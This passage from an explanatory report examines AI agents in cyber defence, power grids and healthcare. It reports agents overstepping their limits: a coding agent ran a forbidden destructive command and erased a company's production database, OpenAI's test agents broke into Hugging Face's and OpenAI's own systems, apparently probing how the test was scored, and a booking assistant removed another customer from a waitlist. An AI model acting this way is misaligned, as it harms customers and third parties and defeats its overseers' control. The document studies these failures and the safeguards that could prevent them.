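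Information about the data loss at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, comes mainly from its founder. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the event to 24 April 2026. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting company. This erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

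The agent had used an access token that PocketOS created to manage web domains. Crane says he didn't know the token also allowed deletion. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed part of this account and corrected another part. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that the token had full permissions and that the agent had called an older interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway also kept separate disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane, who had believed that three months of records were lost.

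Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of an action, written afterwards on request, is weak evidence of what led to it. The safeguards are easier to judge. By Crane's account, a written instruction against destructive commands did not stop the agent from running one. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have given someone time to cancel it.

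Kiro and Cursor were not working as defensive agents, but an agent that isolates machines and installs patches needs similarly broad permissions and would use them during an emergency.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards for the test, but nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. OpenAI had not foreseen the break-in and did not know it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

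METR, a research organisation that reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to its security monitoring tool.

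According to Hugging Face's dates, given in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action was on 9 July, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was nine days after the agents entered the production systems and a week after they lost access. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July.

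Australian officials wrote in July that the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The incident is not evidence of how often agents behave this way in normal use, because the safeguards were off. However, Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

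### Official advice and the evidence of benefit

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the incident with advice on 24 July. It said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders but warned of new risks, including cascading failures across connected systems. It advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, give agents only the permissions they need and require human approval for high-impact actions. It also said that organisations should widen an agent's autonomy only as confidence in it grows, and that they need ways to monitor agents, halt them and reverse their actions. The advice refers readers to the five-country guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for detail.

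Under this advice, the railway company would start by using the agent for triage and investigation, then perhaps let it isolate laptops, while a person still approves the isolation of servers. Minimal permissions would also have helped in the Kiro and PocketOS cases. The advice does not cover false-alarm rates, so an organisation that follows it must still find out how many harmless machines its agent would isolate, and where.

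The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 11 August, after ABC News reported on an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant had reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the removal. That customer had not chosen to deal with an agent, and the same would be true of anyone a defensive agent locked out.

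The Directorate gives no measurements to support its "force multiplier" judgement. Independent evidence on how much defensive agents help in operation is scarce, and incident reports are a poor substitute because they may omit attacks that an agent stops early. A fair test would randomly assign alerts to analysts working alone or with the agent, then compare how many attacks each group missed, how quickly each contained the rest and how many hours legitimate users lost.

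Even at ten attacks a day, each group in such a test would have handled only about 150 attacks after 30 days. If analysts alone caught 95% and analysts with the agent caught 99%, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, as large as the difference itself. An organisation that has ten attacks a year would need to plant simulated ones. False alarms are far more common than attacks, so the organisation could measure them within days.

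*The Rise of Agentic AI* (Atir, 2025) proposes a US registry of agents in critical sectors that would list where they operate, how autonomous they are and what safeguards they have. If operators also had to report when agents wrongly isolated systems and any outages that followed, outsiders could begin to compare the harms of defensive agents with their benefits.

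## Agents in power grids and other physical infrastructure

A power grid can collapse even when all its equipment works as designed. Suppose three identical transmission lines carry 300 megawatts (MW) to a city, 100 MW each, and each can safely carry 140 MW. A tree falls on one line, and its protection equipment disconnects, or "trips", it. The electricity shifts at once to the other two lines, which now carry 150 MW each, 7% above their limit. They heat up and sag until one touches a tree or its protection equipment trips it. The last line then carries 300 MW, more than twice its limit, so it trips too and the city loses power.

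Grid operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. With n identical lines, each may use only (n − 1)/n of its capacity. For three lines the combined limit is 280 MW, so the city was drawing 20 MW too much before the tree fell. Even after the first trip, the operators could stop the cascade by disconnecting 20 MW of customers, called load-shedding, before the second line tripped. The two remaining lines would then carry 140 MW each.

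Real grids have many lines of different lengths and capacities, so engineers calculate the flows with a power-flow solver. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives an example from a standard test network with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Losing the line between buses 54 and 59 pushes two other lines to 118% and 121% of their limits. This could be the first step of a cascade, but the analysis removes only one component at a time and does not follow the overloads further.

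### Where an agent's error could enter

An agent could contribute to the city's blackout at four points.

| Point of entry | Possible error | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Predicts demand of 270 MW when it will be 300 | Live measurements, if operators have time to react |
| Diagnosis | Blames a faulty sensor for the overload reading | A second sensor, or a call to the substation |
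| Switching proposal | Suggests taking a second line out for repairs | A simulation, or an operator who refuses |
| Executed command | Disconnects the second line | Automatic protection and emergency load-shedding |

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "read" tools, which fetch or calculate information, from "write" tools, which change something. It recommends simulation, rule checks or human approval before an agent uses a write tool. Only the last row of the table involves a write tool, but the other three can lead to the same command if a person or another program acts on them.

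In a hypothetical example from *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays the recovery. An outdated manual could start the same sequence without an attacker.

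Forecasts are particularly hard to check in advance because no solver can calculate the right answer. Rojas and colleagues asked three LLMs to predict the output of wind turbines that produce up to about 1,500 kilowatts (kW). Gemini 3 Flash, given two weeks of past data and a plain request, was wrong by an average of 1,031 kW over the next 48 hours. A constant guess of 750 kW would have done better, because its error could never exceed about 750 kW.

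Adding physical rules, a simplified history and wind speeds for the forecast period cut Gemini's error to 190 kW, lower than a conventional neural network's. However, the wind speeds came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, so the improvement is probably larger than a live system would get. The same additions increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's error over three hours from 335 to 1,102 kW. The system could check only a forecast's format and whether its values lay between 0 and 1,500 kW, so a badly wrong forecast could pass.

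### Letting a solver do the arithmetic

Where a solver exists, Rojas and colleagues propose leaving all calculation to it and using the LLM only to interpret the request, choose the tools and explain the result. A final check tests whether the result respects physical limits and whether the LLM has copied the numbers correctly. If either test fails, the system reports the failure instead of giving an answer.

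They tested whether this was necessary on standard networks with randomly altered loads and generator settings. On the 118-bus network, three recent LLMs working without a solver misjudged the flow on each line by an average of 54 to 99 MW. With a solver, the error was below 0.003 MW, which mainly shows that the LLMs called the solver correctly and reported its output faithfully.

Choosing a repair is harder than reporting a calculation. Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o, to choose repairs. It diagnoses a fault, tries an action such as adjusting a generator or disconnecting load, and runs the solver. If problems remain, it tries again, making up to 50 attempts.

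The researchers gave it 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three test networks, including line outages, overloads, abnormal voltages and cases in which the solver initially found no stable solution. For comparison, an LLM without a simulator chose a single action from the same types of repair, and the researchers applied that action and ran the solver once. In the table, a scenario counts as repaired if the solver found a solution with no voltage or line outside its limits.

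| Test network | Repaired, single step | Repaired, GridDebugAgent | Violations, single step | Violations, GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 → 36 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 → 122 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 → 317 | 321 → 162 |
| Total | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 | 497 → 475 | 497 → 237 |

GridDebugAgent removed 52% of the violations, compared with 4% for the single step. The researchers counted the remaining violations by running the solver again, so the agent could not get credit for falsely claiming to have fixed the fault.

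This comparison does not show how much the solver helped, because GridDebugAgent also had many more attempts. Nor does it show whether the agent is better than a conventional optimisation program or an engineer. Performance fell as the networks grew, and the average number of tool calls rose from 13 to 42.5. Rojas and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent running out of attempts. These networks are small public models, whereas an operating grid is far larger and changes while the agent works.

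GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has a similar design with several agents. One finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits, and another tests the loss of each component. They share a structured record of the network and are instructed not to invent numbers. Jin and colleagues ran the system with six LLMs, and all six completed the first task on the 118-bus test network in every run.

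In the second task, Jin and colleagues asked the LLMs for the five most critical lines. Five of the LLMs gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and a worst overload of 165%. The researchers attribute this disagreement to differences between the models, but the worst overload has only one correct value for a given network and settings. Either the five models missed the worst case or GPT-5 Mini was working on a different case. The majority may well be right, but LLMs often share errors, and the researchers had no reference answer. The solver had calculated the effects of each outage, but an LLM still interpreted and ranked them.

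### What the solver does not check

A solver does not share an LLM's blind spots, but its result still depends on the data, limits and objective it is given, any of which can be wrong. Rojas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the input assumptions as well as the result.

Stale data can make a dangerous grid look safe. Suppose the city draws 240 MW and the solver's map shows all three lines in service. Losing one would leave 120 MW on each of the others, which is within the limit. But if a repair crew disconnected a line this morning and nobody updated the map, the city has only two lines, and losing one of them would put all 240 MW on the other. Running the solver again on the same map would not reveal the problem.

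GridMind's printed log shows how difficult such input errors are to interpret. In one session, the generators produced 3,868 MW while customers used 4,242 MW, which is physically impossible. The system reported no voltage or line violations and rated the solution 7.2 out of 10. It was designed to start a recovery procedure if supply and demand differed by more than a tiny amount, but it presented the result anyway.

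The agent mentioned the 374 MW gap and advised the user to investigate. The summary may have omitted a generator, since the log shows 53 and the paper lists 54 for this network. The busiest line in the same session is at only 4% of its limit, which is hard to reconcile with a 137% overload after a single outage unless the two agents used different line limits. A solver would not flag either set of limits as an error.

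An omitted constraint can have worse effects. GridDebugAgent can disconnect customers, and it is scored only on whether the remaining grid is within its limits. A repair that cut off a hospital would therefore score the same as one that adjusted a generator. Someone has to tell the solver which customers must keep their supply.

An agent's explanation can also be wrong when its numbers are right. In Rojas and colleagues' example of a successful repair, GridDebugAgent attributes high voltages at buses 5 and 7 to the loss of a line. Another example in the paper, from the 14-bus network with no line removed, has exactly the same voltages at those buses. If both examples use that network, as the matching numbers suggest, the outage did not cause the high voltages. The repair brought the voltages within limits, but an engineer who trusted the diagnosis would look for the cause in the wrong place.

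### When many companies use AI

Checking each agent separately would also miss problems that arise when several companies' systems act on one grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) explores this in a simulation for RAND, a US research organisation. In the simulation, generators decide how much power to produce and aggregators decide how much demand to serve. They take turns updating their decisions, and a mismatch between supply and demand reduces everyone's payoff.

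A player chooses action a with this probability:

P(a) = exp[T × u(a)] / Σ exp[T × u(a′)]

Here u(a) is the payoff from the action, T determines how strongly the player favours the best action, and the sum runs over every action the player considers. The player is likely to choose a good action but may choose a bad one. In the main experiment, AI-enabled players considered every possible action, while the others considered only actions close to their current one.

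The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting, with one to twelve AI-enabled players of each type. The combined payoff rose towards its maximum and stayed fairly stable when there were only a few of these players. It rose faster with more of them, but a growing number of runs then fell into a much worse state. AI-enabled players occasionally made large mistakes that the others could not offset, whereas a player limited to small changes could make only small mistakes.

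Letting AI-enabled players decide faster, communicate more reliably or favour the best action more strongly did not cause such falls. When the researchers limited the AI-enabled players to small changes as well, the grid settled into a stable state, but its payoff was lower than with a few unrestricted players. Limiting the size of each action may therefore make a grid more stable but less efficient.

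This is weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues call their working paper exploratory, and it had not been peer-reviewed. They could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. Their simulation includes no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and it represents AI as a wider choice of actions, not as an LLM. They recommend human oversight or limiting AI to less critical positions until further research shows whether the effect occurs in other models.

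### Who loses power

An agent can keep a grid stable and still neglect certain places or customers. The cause may be the objective that the solver minimises. Rojas and colleagues' agent for charging electric cars, for example, uses this one:

total electricity cost + λ × Σ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the energy that driver i requested but did not receive, and λ is a large penalty. Taking 10 kilowatt-hours from one driver adds as much to the penalty as taking 1 kilowatt-hour from each of ten drivers. On 20 days of data from a charging site in California, about 29% of charging sessions delivered less energy than requested. The agent matched the solver's results on all 20 days, so it also did not account for how the shortfall was divided among drivers.

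The same kind of objective could concentrate load-shedding in one district. Suppose that disconnecting either 20 MW in the east or 40 MW in the west would relieve an overloaded line. An agent that minimises the total load disconnected will choose the east every time. After ten one-hour events, the east will have lost 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the west nothing. Alternating between the districts would take 100 MWh from the east and 200 MWh from the west, 50% more in total. A solver can enforce a limit on how often each district loses power, but people have to decide whether sharing the outages is worth the extra loss.

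Restoration after a storm involves a similar choice. If an agent always sends repair crews where they can reconnect the most customers per hour, remote villages will usually wait longest. This may be reasonable, as long as the utility chose it openly and knows who depends on electricity for medical equipment. It is harder to defend if the agent also underestimates damage in the villages because their older meters do not report outages automatically.

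The grid experiments by Rojas, Jin, Tapia and their colleagues did not test for this bias in load-shedding or restoration. Tapia and colleagues leave differences between consumers to future work. A utility could look for the bias by comparing how many hours each customer goes without power in areas with similar damage. It could also run the matched-case test from the ambulance example, changing only the district's name.

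### Official principles and unsolved problems

The most detailed official advice on AI in such systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries co-wrote the document. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals as well as power grids. The four principles ask operators to:

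- understand the risks of AI and train staff in them;
- establish whether AI is justified for the task, or whether existing technology would do;
- set clear responsibilities and test the system;
- build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

According to the document, predictive models typically work close to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault, while LLMs typically work in business systems, possibly on data exported from the control network. CISA and its partners recommend exporting data this way so that the AI system has no permanent access to the control network. This would stop an agent in the business system from operating a circuit breaker directly, but the agent could still give bad advice to someone who can operate one.

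The agencies write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also say staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, and the agencies say buyers should insist on being able to switch it off.

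The advice is less exact about how well a system must perform. In a fictional example, an AI system has to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%, but false alarms need only be "rare". The document's table of ten AI risks includes data quality, drift and operators' dependence on AI, but not unequal service between places or customers.

Reviews from 2026 list several unsolved problems. Al-Refai and colleagues found the same four gaps in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. Agents lack safety guarantees for changed conditions or attacks, researchers have no standard way to evaluate how far agents can be trusted, designs rarely include formal verification and monitoring during operation, and human oversight is inadequate. Rojas and colleagues report that their tests did not cover real-time control or the coordination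 of protection equipment, the functions most directly involved in a cascade.

Evidence about cascades that involve AI is especially scarce. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found 157 relevant to new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 relevant to how failures spread between systems. They attribute the difference partly to how hard such cascades are to observe. They also note that researchers usually test AI offline, with known boundaries and full access to the data. Infrastructure operators have to keep the service running, have little time for testing and often cannot inspect a supplier's model.

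Thapa and colleagues therefore propose measuring the time from the start of a fault or unsafe AI behaviour until someone contains it, including the time to confirm the alert and approve a response. In the three-line grid, a detector might flag the first overload within a second, but the city still loses power if approval to shed 20 MW takes ten minutes and the second line trips after five.

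## Agents in healthcare

Suppose a 78-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after falling and hitting her head. She used to take apixaban, a drug that reduces blood clotting, but her doctor stopped it in March because of a bleeding stomach ulcer. Five agents help with her visit, and the second one makes a mistake.

| Step | What the agent does | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|---|
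| Intake | Asks about the fall and her symptoms | Nothing yet, since it does not ask about medicines |
| Summary | Condenses ten years of records into a page | It copies apixaban from a January letter as a current medicine and misses the March letter |
| Triage | Ranks her urgency | She moves up the queue, because blood thinners make a head injury more dangerous |
| Order | Prepares tests and prescriptions | It requests a scan and, when the scan is clear, restarts her "usual" medicines, including apixaban |
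| Follow-up | Sends messages after she goes home | It reminds her to take apixaban and notes in her record that she is on it |

At triage the mistake looks harmless: the patient gets her scan sooner, although somebody else waits longer. It becomes dangerous when the drug is ordered, and the usual automatic checks may not stop it. They check the listed drugs for interactions and the dose against her kidney function, so a correct dose of a drug she should not be taking can pass. By the last step, her record contains two matching entries about apixaban, one of which came from the other.

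Checking the pharmacy's dispensing record, which shows no apixaban since March, or asking the patient would reveal the mistake. Requiring a recent dispensing record before the order agent can restart a medicine would block this order, but it would also delay treatment for patients who get their medicines somewhere the record does not cover.

Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) warn in *AI agents in clinical practice* that a transcription error, which used to leave a flawed note, may now lead an agent to issue a medication order before a clinician intervenes. They present this as a general risk and do not tie it to a particular patient.

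The doctor who signs the order is the last safeguard against an agent's error. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and found a recurring concern that agreement among agents encourages clinicians to defer to them. In this example, the doctor would see a summary, a triage note and a draft order that all mention apixaban, though all three rely on the same old letter. Trials that give clinicians wrong AI advice could help estimate how many doctors would notice the problem.

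An error like this can also harm some groups more than others even if the agent is unbiased. Suppose that 4% of summaries contain a dangerous mistake, whichever group the patient belongs to. If patients who speak the staff's language correct three quarters of these mistakes, 1% of them remain at risk. If patients who need an interpreter correct only a quarter, 3% of them remain at risk. An audit of the agent's summaries would find the same error rate in both groups.

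### What calculators can fix

Some steps in the pathway, such as calculating kidney function or a stroke-risk score, have one right answer, so an agent can leave them to a tool, as the grid agents left power flows to a solver. Goodell and colleagues tested agents that could call a dedicated calculator for such tasks. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reports that the share of wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. Agents also did better with dedicated calculators than when they looked up documents or wrote their own code.

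Ahn does not give the versions of the models, so the 88% and 64% are a poor guide to how well a current model would do unaided. The comparison within each model family is more useful. The same kind of model made far fewer errors when it only had to pick the tool and fill in the numbers, though the 16% error rate is still about one wrong answer in six.

The calculator itself may be wrong. AgentMD, another system in Ahn's review, extracts risk calculators from the medical literature and applies them to patients. Its computing logic was correct 87.6% of the time, and a faulty formula affects every patient who needs it. Even a correct calculator would not have helped the woman with the head injury, because her dose was right for the medicines on the agent's list.

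Ahn also describes an oncology agent by Ferber and colleagues that combined calculators, guidelines, imaging and specialist tools. On 20 fictional cancer patients it made 56 of 64 required tool calls correctly (87.5%), and 223 of its 245 separate responses were clinically correct. Six were potentially harmful. (Xu and colleagues give the 87.5% as the agent's accuracy, which confuses the two measures.)

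Six of the 245 responses (2.4%) were harmful, and the agent gave about 12 responses per patient. If harmful responses fell at random, about a quarter of patients would receive at least one (1 − 0.976¹² ≈ 0.25). The share of patients who receive a harmful response is therefore a better measure of a pathway's safety than the share of responses that are harmful.

### The same patient with a different label

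Researchers usually measure bias with matched cases, as in the ambulance test. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues wrote 1,000 emergency cases in 32 sociodemographic versions each, with the clinical facts unchanged, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine LLMs.

In one study, nine models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning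 nor guidelines explained them.

Not all of these differences mean less care. A homeless patient whom the model sends to urgent care may be safer as a result, or may undergo an unnecessary invasive test. The experiment shows that the label changed the model's answer when it should not have. The experiment tested advice, but in the pathway above, an order agent could turn a recommended psychiatric assessment into a referral, which would then be in the record for the next summary.

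*AgentFairBench* (2026) examines decisions instead of advice. It covers 7,909 decisions by four models in three fields, including which patients to escalate. Its results are mixed, and it does not repeat Omar's study. One test measured the size of the gaps between groups, and another checked whether shuffling the group labels would change the result. The two tests flagged different combinations of model and field. In some of these combinations, scores varied widely but no group was consistently favored.

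The benchmark also corrects an error in measuring bias. To allow for noise, auditors often compare the gap between groups with the gap between two runs of the same case. With six groups, this comparison overstates the model's bias. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.53. Noise alone therefore makes the gap between groups about 2.25 times as large as the gap between runs.

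*AgentFairBench* found no clear pattern, but this is weak evidence against Omar's result. It had 12 or 24 matched sets, and reliably detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) would take about 50. Three of its four models also came from one vendor.

*Disparity Laundering* (2026) tested teams of agents on triage. On 60 cases, a team of identical Qwen3 agents gave Black and White versions of the same patients triage levels that differed by an average of 0.047. A vote on the agents' first answers, before discussion, produced a gap of 0.044, so discussion barely changed it. A team of Mistral agents had a gap of 0.069. These differences are small, and they are uncertain because there were only 60 cases.

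The Qwen3 team's overall accuracy is more alarming. The team chose the right triage level for 43% of patients, ranked 42% as less urgent than they were and 14% as more urgent. Its average error was about 0.8 levels, roughly 17 times the racial gap. A hospital that checked only for demographic bias might approve this system.

Removing demographic details from the text given to the agents brought the gap to zero and left accuracy about the same. When two versions of a case differ only in a demographic label, deleting the label makes them identical, so the gap had to be zero. Real patients also differ in details that hint at their demographics, such as address, insurer or language, and these remain after the label is deleted. The simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) accounts for this by including some pairs of clinically identical patients who differ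 only in a hint, such as the brand of their phone.

The labels and hints to test depend on the country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, varied whether patients were Han or from an ethnic minority and whether they had health insurance. A checklist written for American hospitals would miss the distinction between Han and minority patients.

### When cost stands in for need

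The best-known case of bias in healthcare software involved a predictive model, not an agent. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American program that chose patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but need is hard to measure, so the program predicted the cost of their care instead. Black patients had received less care than equally ill White patients, so their care had cost less, and the program ranked them as less in need.

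Suppose two people are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care a year. The first receives all of it. The second lives far from a clinic and cannot take time off work, so receives only $6,000 worth. A model that predicts cost accurately will predict $10,000 for the first and $6,000 for the second. If the extra-care programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will accept the first person and reject the second, even though the second needed it more.

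Testing the model's predictions against actual bills would show that they are accurate, and more data would make it better at predicting bills rather than health needs. The bias can also last, because a sick patient with a low bill gets no extra care and next year's bill is low again. To find the problem, somebody has to directly compare the health of patients who have the same score, using measures such as blood pressure or the number of chronic illnesses.

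A time limit can have a similar effect. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* discusses a predictive tool that helps decide who is offered a donated liver in Britain. The tool counts the benefit of a transplant only over the first five years. If a 25-year-old would gain 40 years of life and a 65-year-old would gain ten, the tool credits each with five at most. A patient group pointed this out through official channels in 2015, long before the tool came into use.

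Agents can inherit such proxies from the tools they call or acquire new ones from their instructions. For example, a hospital that tells its agents to shorten the average stay is using length of stay as a proxy for good care, and patients with nobody at home to look after them will count against the target.

### A simulated transplant committee

A liver transplant committee has to weigh need, likely benefit and fairness because there are fewer livers than patients. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues replaced the committee with four LLM agents in the roles of hepatologist (liver specialist), surgeon, cardiologist and social worker. According to *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026), the agents read AI-written summaries of cases from the US transplant registry. They recommended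 a transplant if it was likely to improve survival at six months or one year, and declined it if something ruled it out or no benefit was likely.

Across 8,412 cases, the reported accuracy was 98.2% for conditions that rule out a transplant, 94.9% for benefit at six months and 92.0% at one year. UHN, the hospital network where the study took place, swaps the last two figures in *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, but York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* agrees with Kolbinger and Kather.

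York's account explains where the cases came from. The registry patients were all people who had received a liver, and the researchers created a simulated group with known reasons for refusal. This limits what the accuracy figures can show in three ways:

- Most recipients survive the first year. If 90% did, a committee that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time, so 92% means little without the actual survival rate.
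- Survival is not the same as benefit. Some recipients might have lived through the year without a new liver, and the data cannot show which.
- The hardest decisions concern patients whom real committees turned down or never saw, and the registry group contains none of them.

The summaries are also a weak point. All four agents read the same summary, so an omission in it would mislead the whole committee, as the old letter misled everyone who dealt with the woman on apixaban.

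### Fair overall, unfavourable to some

Hasjim and colleagues measured fairness by disparate impact, which compares how often two groups receive the favourable decision:

disparate impact = share of the group recommended / share of the reference group recommended

Kolbinger and Kather report that the committee's decisions were fair overall, but that it recommended transplants somewhat less often for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, and people whose liver disease began in the bile ducts. Less expectedly, it also did so for patients from well-off areas and those whose schooling ended at grade school.

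Both statements can be true because the ratio hides differences when most people receive the favourable decision. A common rule of thumb, taken from US employment law, accepts any ratio of at least 0.8. The figures here are invented:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Disparate impact | Women declined, relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 2 times as often |
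| Large gap | 95% | 76% | 0.80 | 4.8 times as often |

Both rows pass. In the first, the committee's approvals are nearly even between men and women, but it turns away twice as many women as men. Refusals matter more than approvals for a patient who will die without a transplant.

Sample size adds to the effect. With about 8,400 cases split evenly between two groups and approval rates near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. A study this large can detect a two-point gap, which is far too small to violate the 0.8 rule. Researchers can then correctly report both that the ratio meets the rule and that one group is at a disadvantage.

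A lower rate does not prove bias either, since the groups may differ in health. Primary biliary cholangitis, a bile-duct disease, mainly affects women, so the findings on sex and disease type may partly overlap. A better test would compare how often the committee would have wrongly declined patients in each group, counting only those who survived the year. The registry has the outcomes needed to do this for recipients, but the right decision for everyone else is unknown. Kim, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty about judging LLMs on kidney allocation by their accuracy.

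*When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from a simulated liver committee, possibly the same one. It argues that even accurate agents can systematically disadvantage patients by sex, ethnicity and social position, and attributes this to proxies such as insurance type, education and neighbourhood deprivation. That explanation fits the result for grade-school education but not the one for well-off areas, where a bias against poverty would have had the opposite effect. Rerunning the cases without the social details would show how much they mattered.

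Human decisions are uneven too. In a study of more than 160,000 transplant candidates from 2010 to 2020, researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital found that the odds of doctors accepting an offered liver were 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients. For lungs, the odds were 20% lower. If doctors accepted 30% of liver offers for White patients, 7% lower odds would mean they accepted about 28.5% for Black patients. The researchers did not conclude that clinicians' bias was the main cause. An agent committee could still be an improvement if its gaps were smaller, but showing this would require comparing agents and doctors on the same candidates, including those the doctors refused. According to UHN, the team is now evaluating the system at several centres internationally.

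### Advice, prediction and action

The harm that reviews of medical AI describe comes mostly from systems that could not act. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, examined six cases and warn readers not to treat them as direct evidence about fully autonomous agents. Four of the six concern the behaviour of an AI system:

| Case | Type of system | Problem |
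|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, United States | Predictive model | Missed cases and false alerts |
| Babylon Health, United Kingdom | Symptom-checking chatbot | Risk of wrong triage and delayed care |
| ChatGPT, several countries | General chatbot | Invented references in medical text |
| Skin-disease software, United States | Predictive model | Worse results on darker skin |

The other two examples are a dispute over patient data that a British hospital trust shared with Google DeepMind, and a 2022 Chinese rule that forbids automatically generated prescriptions. The Chinese rule applies at the step where the summary became an order in the first example. It requires an identifiable doctor to be responsible for each prescription, although the doctor could still sign a wrong one.

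An agent with the same flaw as the sepsis model could do more harm. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model alerts staff to patients who may be developing it. Xu and colleagues report that within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, its alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, which is 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43 / 0.65). They treat this as drift, a change over time that makes earlier test results unreliable. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the patients who remained were probably sicker. The model only issued alerts, so the false ones wasted staff time. An agent that ordered blood tests and antibiotics after each alert would have more than doubled those orders per patient before anyone had worked out why alerts were rising.

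Harm from an agent that acts may also be hard to recognise in hospital records. If the woman on apixaban bled, the hospital would probably file a medication error under the name of the doctor who signed the order. The agent would appear in the report only if someone traced the prescription back to the summary. Until hospitals record on incident forms whether software wrote or carried out the order, a low number of reports would be weak evidence that agent-related harm is rare.

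The agents already used in healthcare mainly do administrative work, which can still affect treatment. For example, some handle prior authorisation, in which an insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient receives it. Cohere Health, a company that automates this, says that it handles more than 12 million requests a year and approves 90% of them automatically, leaving about 1.2 million that are not approved automatically. If requests from some clinics or for some illnesses are in this group more often, those patients wait longer, and the delay would not be visible in the 90% figure. Xu and colleagues note that the figures come from the vendor and need an independent audit. They also suggest that insurers could use such agents to find more grounds for refusal.

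### What the evidence maps find missing

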